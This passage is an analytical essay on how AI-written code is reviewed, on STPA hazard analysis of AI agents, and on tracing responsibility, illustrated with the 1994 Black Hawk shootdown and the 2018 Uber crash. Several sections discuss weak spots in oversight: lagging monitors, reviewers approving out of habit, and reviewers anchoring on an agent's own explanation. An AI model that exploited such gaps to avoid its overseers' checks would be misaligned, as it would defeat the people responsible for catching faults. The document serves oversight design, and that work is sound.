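Several studies from 2026 look at how people review code as AI agents write more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company under a "2x" mandate for work with AI. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviewers' approvals without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically. Automatic approval would count as a higher level on a scale, but an engineer who approves without comment is still at level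 5. However, changes written with AI received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, so not all the evidence points toward less attention.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code from AI agents over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviews also took longer to arrive, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers were overloaded and approving out of habit. That would fit Rasmussen's account well. But better code from the agents could also raise approvals and reduce comments, and neither figure measures how many faults the reviewers missed.

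The cause may not be specific to AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers public code from 224 organizations that work on AI, found that human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including changes with no detectable AI use. The gap in review rates between AI and other changes disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

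Other results suggest the opposite. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that studies of the dataset Yu and colleagues used disagree about whether review effort rises or falls, depending on which agents and projects they include.

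These studies measure how reviewing changed, which is only half of what we need to estimate a safety margin. The fall from 89% to 68% could have used up most of that company's margin, or it could have removed checks that rarely caught anything. To find out, someone would have to measure how many faults now get through and how many the company can repair in time.

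## The case for mapping who controls what: STAMP and STPA

Before a company can count the faults that get past its safeguards, it has to know which person or program should have stopped each one and what information that would have required. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned Rasmussen's view of safety as a control problem into an accident model called STAMP. She and her colleagues then used STAMP to build STPA, a procedure for finding hazards before an accident.

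### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers traditionally analysed safety by splitting a system into parts, estimating how often each part fails and combining the estimates. According to *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this method assumes that the parts work independently, that each behaves the same alone as it does in the system, that no feedback loops connect them, and that an analyst can examine their interactions in pairs and add up the results. These assumptions suit simple machinery but not the software company, where the value of the release engineer's check depends on who wrote the summary she reads.

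One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft touched the ground, and sensors on the legs signalled the touchdown. The sensors also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements didn't include this. In the handbook's account, the software shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the surface, even though the sensors, software and engines had all worked as designed.

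Leveson describes such accidents with four terms. A controller, like the landing software, is a person, team or program that makes decisions to keep something in a desired state. A control action is a command it gives, such as "shut down the engines". Feedback is the information it receives about the thing it controls, here the signals from the legs. The process model is the controller's representation of that thing's current state. The landing software's model was that the spacecraft had landed, and its command would have been correct if that were true.

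STAMP stands for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, which Leveson sets out in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. It treats safety as the enforcement of constraints, such as "the engines must not shut down before touchdown". Accidents happen when nobody has set the necessary constraint or when the controllers don't enforce it. A broken part can cause this, but so can a controller's wrong model of the process or conflicting commands from two controllers. Control also includes training, company policy and law, so one control diagram can show a brake, a pilot and a regulator. An arrow from one to another means that the first has authority over the second, though the second may not obey.

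### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear and the crews were experienced. Over two years, investigators found more than 130 mistakes, by one official's count, but no single cause. Leveson, Allen and Storey used the accident to try out STAMP in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*.

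After the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition set up a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel to protect Kurdish refugees. An AWACS aircraft, a flying radar and command station, directed coalition flights there. One controller on board handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. A surveillance section identified unknown aircraft. Another officer, the Airborne Command Element, enforced the rules on when pilots could fire.

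Coalition aircraft had orders to stay out of the zone each day until fighters had checked it for hostile aircraft. The Black Hawks had an official exception because they often flew to Zakhu, a town near the border, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. That morning the Black Hawk crews entered the zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu. They kept using the radio frequency and identification code for flights outside the zone, and the pilots didn't know that a separate code applied inside it. Half an hour later they took off for Irbil, deep in the zone. They gave the controller only the call sign for Irbil, "Lima", which he didn't recognize or look up.

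The F-15s entered about an hour after the helicopters had. Around then, the Black Hawks flew into mountains, their radar signals faded, and the "H" that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS screens. Two minutes later, the lead F-15 pilot's radar picked up a low, slow aircraft that didn't return the right code. When he reported it, the AWACS crew said they had no radar contact there. He tried a second identification mode, which showed a friendly reply for one second and none for the next four or five. When he reported again, a controller confirmed a radar return at that spot but didn't mention that it might be friendly.

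The lead pilot flew past to look and mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq used. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", but later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot told the AWACS that he was about to engage, checked the code once more and fired. His wingman shot down the other helicopter.

The equipment had worked as intended, except perhaps for the second identification mode, whose brief reply nobody has fully explained. The people in control, however, had process models that didn't match the situation:

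| Controller | What they believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | No friendly helicopters were in the zone | Two were, under an exception the pilots hadn't heard of |
| AWACS controller for flights to and from the zone | The helicopters were near the border | They were deep inside |
| Airborne Command Element | The pilots would ask him before firing on an unidentified aircraft | The pilots seem to have understood the rule differently |
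| Commander of the whole task force | Every squadron received the helicopters' flight plans | The F-16 squadron did, and the F-15 squadron didn't |

Split responsibilities made these mistakes hard to correct. The controller in charge of flights to and from the zone never handed the helicopters over to the controller in charge of flights inside it, and no written procedure covered such a handoff. The surveillance section thought it was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, but the other controllers thought it had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere. Air Force regulations made the section responsible for unknown aircraft in the zone.

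The Army and the Air Force had separate chains of command that met only at the top of the task force. The Air Force had also bought new anti-jamming radios for its F-15s that the Army's Black Hawks lacked, so the pilots couldn't have talked even on the same frequency unless the F-15s switched to the ordinary mode. The F-15 pilots' orders listed the types of aircraft that required this switch, but left out Black Hawks.

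A person decided to fire, which puts the decision at or near level 1 of the ten-level scale. The scale cannot represent the information he lacked or the controllers who could have given it to him.

### Snook's drift and Leveson's missing feedback

Snook's *Friendly Fire* uses behavioural science to explain the same accident, first separately for individuals, groups and organizations, and then across all three. His best-known idea is practical drift, in which crews gradually replace a written procedure with whatever works in their own part of the operation. This causes no trouble until two groups suddenly depend on each other and each expects the other to follow the written procedure.

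The missing handoff fits this idea, which is close to Rasmussen's migration. The helicopters usually stayed near the border and soon left the zone. Handing them over twice for a short visit probably seemed wasteful, so the AWACS crews had stopped doing it. Leveson and colleagues accept that practice had drifted, but they dispute one of Snook's explanations, that the handoff was missed because a broken computer terminal interfered with communication between the two controllers. They point out that crews normally skipped the handoff even when the controllers sat side by side. If so, fixing the terminal might have helped the controllers talk more, but it wouldn't have restored the handoff.

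Leveson and colleagues put more weight on why nobody in command noticed the drift. The task force commander regularly flew on the helicopters as a passenger, and the AWACS seemed to him to be tracking them properly. He also flew F-16s and saw the helicopters' schedules at the F-16 briefings, but he didn't know that the head of that squadron had gone out of his way to get them. His conclusions were reasonable given what he saw, but he had no formal audit that could have corrected them. Snook's theory would lead a commander to expect practice to depart from procedure, and the control structure shows where to place an audit that would detect the departure.

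Both accounts were written with hindsight. They also rely on statements from people who faced possible court martial, and the pilots' explanations a week after the shootdown differed significantly from their first ones. The evidence of what was on the radar screens is much stronger than the evidence of what anyone believed.

### STPA in four steps

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the same ideas to a system that hasn't had an accident. The invented software company can use it to analyze the command "release this change".

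To **define the purpose** of the analysis, the analyst lists the losses the company wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. If the loss is that a stranger reads a customer's bill, the hazard is "the live product sends invoices to the wrong address". Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that every invoice must go to the right address. A second constraint is that if invoices do go to the wrong address, the company must notice and stop them. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard. An analyst who writes "the reviewing agent makes a mistake" will look only for that agent's mistakes.

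**Draw the control structure.** The analyst records who commands whom and what information comes back:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Requests the feature | The finished feature |
| Planning agent | Assigns parts to the coding agents | Their progress reports |
| Reviewing agent | Returns code, passes it on, or deploys it after approval | The new code and the test results |
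| Release engineer | Releases or holds the change | The reviewing agent's summary |
| On-call engineer | Withdraws or repairs a live feature | Alerts and logs |

The table shows that the product manager, who knows the customers best, sees nothing until the feature is finished, and by then she has no command that could stop it.

**Identify unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst looks for a situation in which each one leads to the hazard:

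| "Release this change" | Unsafe when |
|---|---|
| Not given | Invoices are going to the wrong addresses, and the engineer doesn't release the repair |
| Given when unsafe | The change assumes one billing address per customer, and some customers have two |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The invoice feature goes live before a database change that it depends on |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A gradual release keeps reaching more customers after the first complaints |

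The last row applies only to commands that continue for some time. If the company releases every change to all customers at once, the analyst can mark the row "not applicable".

**Find the loss scenarios.** The analyst now has to explain why somebody would give the unsafe command. The change with the wrong assumption needs two decisions to go live, since the reviewing agent has to pass it and the release engineer has to approve it. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers who share a process may make assumptions about each other's actions. That happens here:

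| Controller | Process model | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing agent | The code fits the plan, and a person will check that the plan suits the customers | The engineer never sees the plan |
| Release engineer | The agent has checked that the change suits the customers | The agent compared the code only with the plan |

The engineer and the agent both followed their instructions, but the feedback between them is flawed. The summary shows "passed" but not what the agent checked, and the agent gets no information about what the engineer has read.

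The company could therefore require the summary to name the documents the agent used and list every claim about customers that nobody has confirmed. The deployment tool would then block the release until the product manager confirmed each claim. This would prevent the unsafe release, but it could also block a repair at two in the morning while she is asleep, which belongs in the "not given" row of the table of unsafe control actions. One solution is to let the on-call engineer withdraw the feature without anyone's approval. Withdrawing is also a command, so the analyst has to consider the same four ways it could be unsafe. For instance, the old version of the invoice page may no longer work if the database has changed in the meantime.

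Coactive design also led to a question for the product manager. STPA adds the harm that waiting for her answer could cause, because the analyst has to consider missing and late commands as well as wrong ones. The number of questions in STPA grows with the number of commands instead of the number of pairs of parties. The control structure above has nine commands, and the analyst asks four questions about each, for a total of 36. However, each question can have several answers, and each answer can have several causes.

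Like coactive design, STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so the company would still have to measure how often the two checks miss the same faults.

### STPA compared with older methods

Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with each part and lists how it could fail and what would follow. Leveson and Thomas, two of STPA's main advocates, claim that every comparison has shown STPA to find all the causes that these methods find, and many more, at much lower cost.

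*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA on safety-critical software. STPA covered a larger number of different software safety requirements, but it took longer for analysts with little or no experience. The three methods didn't differ significantly in how easy they were to understand and use. Covering more requirements doesn't prove that a system will have fewer accidents.

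*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to examine the reliability of the company's services. They found defects that, if corrected early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging for so little effort, although it is an estimate about incidents that had already happened. Mylius also applied STPA to an AI company's internal research agent and concluded that the method can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

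### Hazard analyses of AI agents

The fullest recent application, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), analyses a generic AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent, a situation much like the software company's. It reconstructs the developer's safeguards from public documents, so its findings don't describe any particular company.

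The three controllers in the control structure are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. One unsafe control action is the safety team shutting down the agent too late. This can happen even if the team has the right procedure and the authority to use it, because the warning waits in a queue or the decision takes too long. The public material includes monitoring with a 30-minute delay. If an agent made one change every two minutes, it would make 15 changes before a warning reached anyone. A level of automation would show that people can stop the agent, but not whether they can do so in time.

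Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, STECA, to look for gaps in the published safety frameworks, and found about 50. The documents mention the authority to pause or restrict a system without saying who holds it. They name someone who can expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody with the matching authority to reduce it. The developers may well have assigned these roles internally, but an outsider can't tell. The same gap in a company's own documents would be a good reason to ask who holds the authority.

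Carlucci and colleagues also used a third method, FRAM, which traces how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into an accident. It led them to describe a pattern they call rationale-anchored review. The coding agent delivers its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation tends to confirm the agent's stated intent instead of judging the code independently. The problem is worse for a release engineer who relies on a summary. Carlucci and colleagues don't claim to have observed this effect, since only the developers have the data to confirm it.

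AI can also do some of the analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), language models worked through the checklist of unsafe control actions effectively. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool for finding hazards and found hazards in the tool itself, including a model call that nobody logs, documents that name different versions of the model, and a report that is emailed with unresolved errors.

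Research on groups of agents supports the focus on interactions. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 197 works on the security of systems with several language-model agents and concluded that these systems can fail in ways that local checks may miss. It also warns against attributing every failure in a group of agents to the group, because a single agent might have failed the same way. An analyst who blames the interaction between the planning agent and the reviewing agent should therefore check whether one agent doing both jobs would make the same mistake.

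Control structures become harder to use when the agents belong to different organizations. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around the parts that its designers can influence. A customer's purchasing agent that automatically reads and pays a company's invoices falls outside that company's boundary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents under one organization, agents from several organizations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. Failures between organizations can be beyond the control of any one of them. An analyst can still draw both companies' agents, but the diagram may show no controller above them. Identifying that gap is useful, although the company can't fill it alone.

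### Different analysts, different hazards

STPA depends on judgment, so two analysts may disagree about which losses matter, where the system ends and who counts as a controller. Carlucci and colleagues expect that others would derive different hazards from the same documents. They argue that this is true of all qualitative safety methods, and that STPA at least records the judgments so others can challenge them. Leveson and Thomas add that later steps can make up for some mistakes. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will skip it when looking for unsafe commands, but should reach the same scenario later when looking for missing or delayed feedback.

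Leaving a controller out of the diagram is a more serious problem. An analyst who mapped only the Air Force's side of the operation in Iraq would have had no reason to ask what the Army's helicopter crews knew. The handbook calls the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this applies only to the ways a given command can go wrong. The analyst can still miss a command, a situation or a cause.

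A company can estimate roughly how many loss scenarios it has missed by having two teams look for them separately. Suppose one team finds 30, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team has found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all scenarios, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about 4 are still missing. But this assumes that the teams miss scenarios independently. If both start from the same incomplete diagram, they will miss the same scenarios and the estimate will be too low.

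AI agents are harder to analyse than the handbook's brake controllers because an engineer can't look up an agent's process model in a specification. A brake controller's specification gives its process model, which may consist of a few variables such as "the aircraft has landed". A reviewing agent's process model depends on the language model's training, its instructions and the text it has just read, and the agent's own explanation of a decision may leave out what influenced it.

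Analysts face a similar problem with people, as the conflicting testimony about the shootdown shows. They can list the false beliefs that would lead a controller to issue an unsafe command, and guard against each one with feedback or an outside barrier, without knowing what the controller believes. For example, a deployment tool that blocks unconfirmed claims about customers works whatever the reviewing agent's process model contains. Leveson and Thomas also extend STPA to security by asking how an adversary could forge or block the feedback. An analyst who doesn't trust an AI agent could treat the agent as the adversary.

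Tests can show some of what the design doesn't. The company could give the reviewing agent changes with known false assumptions and record which ones it approves. The results hold only for the language model tested. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitoring still reflects the old model. The company would have to repeat the tests before each upgrade, including those its supplier describes as minor.

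## The case for tracing responsibility: many hands and human control

A control diagram can show a company how a wrong invoice reached a customer. The customer may want to know who is responsible for it, and in a function with eight parties, each can blame another. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore judge an arrangement by whether its results can be traced to a person.

### Many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in government, where many officials shape each decision. One common response blames whoever is at the top of the hierarchy, and another blames the whole group. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. The first may blame a minister who never heard of the decision,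 and the second treats a clerk who objected to it the same as the clerk who drafted it. He prefers to judge each person by whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they acted freely and knew what they were doing.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, where teams and companies write most software. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are treating software errors as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the four barriers for machine learning. The invented software company could run into all of them over one invoice. Eight parties had a part in the change, the developer calls the wrong address a bug, the manager blames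 the planning agent, and the supplier of the language model points to its terms of service.

### Four kinds of responsibility

People often treat responsibility as though it meant only liability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out. At least four different things can go missing:

| Kind | Question | How it can be missing from every individual |
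|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Would the harm have happened without this person? | The others' actions were enough to cause it |
| Blame | Did they know better, and could they have acted differently? | Each acted reasonably on what they had heard |
| Liability | Who must pay or face punishment under the law? | Nobody's conduct meets the legal test, or a contract excludes the claim |
| Duty to prevent | Whose job was it to stop this? | Nobody's job includes the necessary check |

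Together, the three small changes to the company's release process let through more faults than the on-call engineer could repair, but reversing any one of them wouldn't have brought the number of faults back within that limit. If a cause is something without which the harm wouldn't have happened, none of the three people who made the changes caused the overload.

Lawyers use a finer test for such cases, under which an action counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Any two of the three changes were enough, and each change was a necessary part of two such pairs, so all three people contributed. The test doesn't settle who is to blame, because none of them knew what the other two had done.

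The other kinds of responsibility can also exist without one another. If an invoice reveals a customer's purchases to a stranger, the company may have to pay compensation although no employee did anything blameworthy. Nobody had a duty to confirm the planning agent's assumption that each customer has one billing address. The company can do most about duties, because it can assign them before anything goes wrong. Thompson discussed the design of organizations in a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017).

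### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control came from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that humans should keep control over the use of lethal force but lacked a detailed account of what that required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer such an account and also apply it to civilian technology. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is present and causes the result, but may lack the information or the options to influence it sensibly.

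According to a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who stays indoors because of a severe phobia, although a stranger outside needs help, fails the first condition, and someone who acts after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into two necessary conditions for a system that includes machines.

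**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, both in the situation that arose and in others that could have. One of their examples is an image classifier that correctly separated photographs of wolves and huskies. It had learned to detect snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. A husky in the snow would have fooled it, so it wasn't tracking wolves even when its answers were right.

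The reasons a system tracks can belong to people other than its operator. A self-driving car might track the reasons of the legislators who wrote the traffic rules rather than those of a passenger who wants to speed. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under her control, and she is clearly to blame.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably react morally to them because of those effects. This person doesn't need to be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

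Several people can each meet half of the tracing condition without anyone meeting all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. This leaves a responsibility gap even though everyone means well.

The release engineer at the software company is in the same position as the commanders. She knows her approval makes her answerable, but she overestimates what the reviewing agent checks. The developer who maintains the agent knows its limits and assumes she catches what it misses. Neither meets both parts of the tracing condition.

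Tracking fails as well. The product manager wants each invoice to go to the address the customer has chosen, and the release process should respond to that. Suppose no customer has a second address yet. Every invoice arrives correctly and the engineer's approvals look well founded, but the process would have released the same code if half the customers had two addresses. As with the wolves and the snow, the results are right for a reason unrelated to what people care about. Tracking fails even though the engineer is present throughout and the release, at level 5, waits for her approval.

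### A death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

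| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and disregards her earlier positions at each switch | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
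| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

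It also listed contributing factors beyond the operator's conduct. Uber's engineers had built a system that didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them. The engineers had added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking at false alarms. If braking within the system's limits couldn't prevent a crash, the system wouldn't brake hard to reduce the impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In a simulation by Volvo that assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

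The managers had removed the second person from each car about five months earlier, which let Uber run more test vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did check some, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash. Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management.

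Arizona, for its part, didn't ask companies that tested with a person in the car to submit an application or a safety plan.

The tracing condition can be applied to each of these parties:

| Party | Understanding of the system | Awareness of having to answer for it | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Trained in its limits | Knew that she had to intervene | Watched the road |
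| Engineers | Knew how it braked | Unknown; the design relied on the operator | Kept a working emergency brake |
| Managers | Had caught operators using phones | Unclear, without a safety plan that assigned duties | Kept the second person, watched the recordings |
| State | Little, since it required no safety plan | Had general authority over its roads | Required a plan before testing |

On a literal reading, the operator satisfies the condition. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash, and she worked under a policy that banned phones. So it is hard to call this a pure responsibility gap. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also expect designers to find out whether people are able and motivated in practice to do their part. The NTSB considered people very poor at monitoring automation for failures and warned that they become less attentive as failures become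 rarer. Uber gave this task to one person, though trained people predictably do it badly, and seldom checked whether she was doing it.

### Who absorbed the blame

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. None of its engineers or managers faced criminal charges.

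In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names such outcomes after the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the driver. In her comparison, the human operator of an automated system takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organization behind it rather than the person. She developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused on the operators' errors.

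Elish's term fits the Tempe crash only in part. It describes people who are blamed although they had limited control, and the operator convicted in Tempe could probably have prevented the crash by looking up. The term better fits how the criminal consequences were distributed, since they all fell on the person with the least influence over how the car braked, how many people sat in it and who reviewed the recordings.

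A description of the crash that followed only the criminal case would have missed almost everything worth changing. Uber's engineers and managers made another crash less likely. They kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, programmed the system to account for people outside crosswalks, and put a second person back in each car. They also installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

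### Article 14 and chains of agents

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight of high-risk AI systems a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

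These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has moved the dates for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 requires much of what tracing requires, since an overseer must understand the system as well as be able to stop it. It is easiest to apply when there is one system, one provider and one deployer. The invoice feature probably isn't high-risk, but suppose the software company also uses a chain of agents to hire people. One supplier's agent reads applications and discards the unsuitable ones, another supplier's agent ranks the rest, and a third agent invites the top ten to an interview. If these are separate systems, each overseer can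 be competent to oversee one of them while nobody understands what the three do together. The person who oversees the ranking can override it, but she can't reinstate applicants the first agent discarded, because she never sees them.

The Act offers some ways to close this gap. If the company's own changes make a system high-risk, the company can take on the provider's duties, including designing the oversight. Article 25 also requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, with an exception for some free and open-source tools. But a company first has to decide where one system ends and the next begins, and a chain that an agent assembles for each task may have no fixed boundary.

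For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate confirmation matters here, as it did for the release engineer's check, but two officers who look at the same poor image may still make the same mistake.

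### Recording who delegated what

Several recent proposals would make it easier to trace an agent's action back to a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the login standards that websites already use. A service would receive credentials that identify the user, the agent and what the user has authorized the agent to do. Without a system like this, when an agent works through a person's account, the log can make its actions look like the person's own.

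According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), whoever splits up and delegates a task should also settle how much authority passes to the other party, who is responsible and accountable, and where each role ends. Under Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), organizations should likewise make humans meaningfully accountable for their agents.

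At the software company, such a record could show that the planning agent acted on the product manager's request, had permission to divide the work, and assumed one billing address per customer. If the record had a field for who confirmed each assumption, that field would be empty for the billing address. An investigator would find the gap in minutes, and the company could block any release whose record has an empty field.

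A record of an approval can prove that the release engineer clicked "approve" at 4:12 p.m., but not that she understood what she approved. It might even make her easier to blame, because hers is the last human name recorded before the failure. To spread responsibility more fairly, the company would also have to record who made the decisions that affected her check, such as shortening the summaries and increasing her workload.

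### A name is not enough

A company can comply with tracing superficially by naming a "responsible person" for each agent and having them sign a form, while changing nothing else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that their condition requires understanding, so a name alone doesn't meet it. They also insist that tracing is meant mainly to ensure that somebody is able and willing to prevent an accident, rather than to find someone to blame afterward. A signature from someone with no time to review the release and no power to stop it provides neither understanding nor prevention.

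That reply would be more convincing if the theory included a standard for how much understanding is enough. Nobody fully understands a large language model, so a strict standard would rule out every agent built on one. A loose standard would admit almost anyone, because a person with access to the manual is arguably "in a position to understand". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tracking may need a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but they give no comparable threshold for tracing.

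Later work has also concentrated on tracking. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio work out the tracking condition for cars that can switch between human and automated driving. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that current accounts contain an ambiguity and tries to resolve it so that designers can use them.

A defender might answer that the law manages without an exact threshold. Courts decide whether a doctor or an engineer took reasonable care, and they expect more when more is at stake. But courts can draw on a profession's settled practice, and people who supervise AI agents don't have much of one yet.

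A company could set its own threshold by testing how well people predict what an agent will do. Suppose it shows the release engineer 20 faulty changes and asks which ones the reviewing agent will pass. The agent misses 20% of faults, so it will pass about 4. If she predicts that it will catch all 20, she will score about 80% but be wrong about every case where her own judgment matters, so the useful score is how many of the 4 she identifies.

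The pass mark is still a choice, and it should depend on how much harm a missed fault could do. The test also covers only the first half of tracing, so the company would have to ask separately whether she knows that she will answer for the result and whether she can stop it. If nobody passes, the company should train someone, give the agent a narrower task, or accept that it is releasing changes that no one can properly answer for. Adding agents makes this harder, because one person may then have to predict the mistakes of dozens of them.

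## Does a level of automation predict performance in complex workplaces?

A company that gives its agents more to do wants to know how well its people will cope when an agent makes a mistake. Many defenders of levels think experiments already give a general answer. They say that a higher degree of automation, Wickens's combined measure of stages and levels, has regular effects on performance, workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next). Critics reply that the evidence for these effects comes mostly from students doing simple laboratory tasks alone.

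### The lumberjack effect

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare automation to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. For example, surgeons using a more automated navigation aid should work faster, more accurately and with less effort while the aid functions, but perform worse when it fails. The usual explanation is that people who no longer choose the actions lose track of the process, and then have to take over without knowing its state.

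Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they gave manual work rank 0 and ranked the other conditions by degree of automation. They then ranked the conditions by their results, giving two of them different ranks only if the difference was statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they tend neither to agree nor to disagree.

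| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
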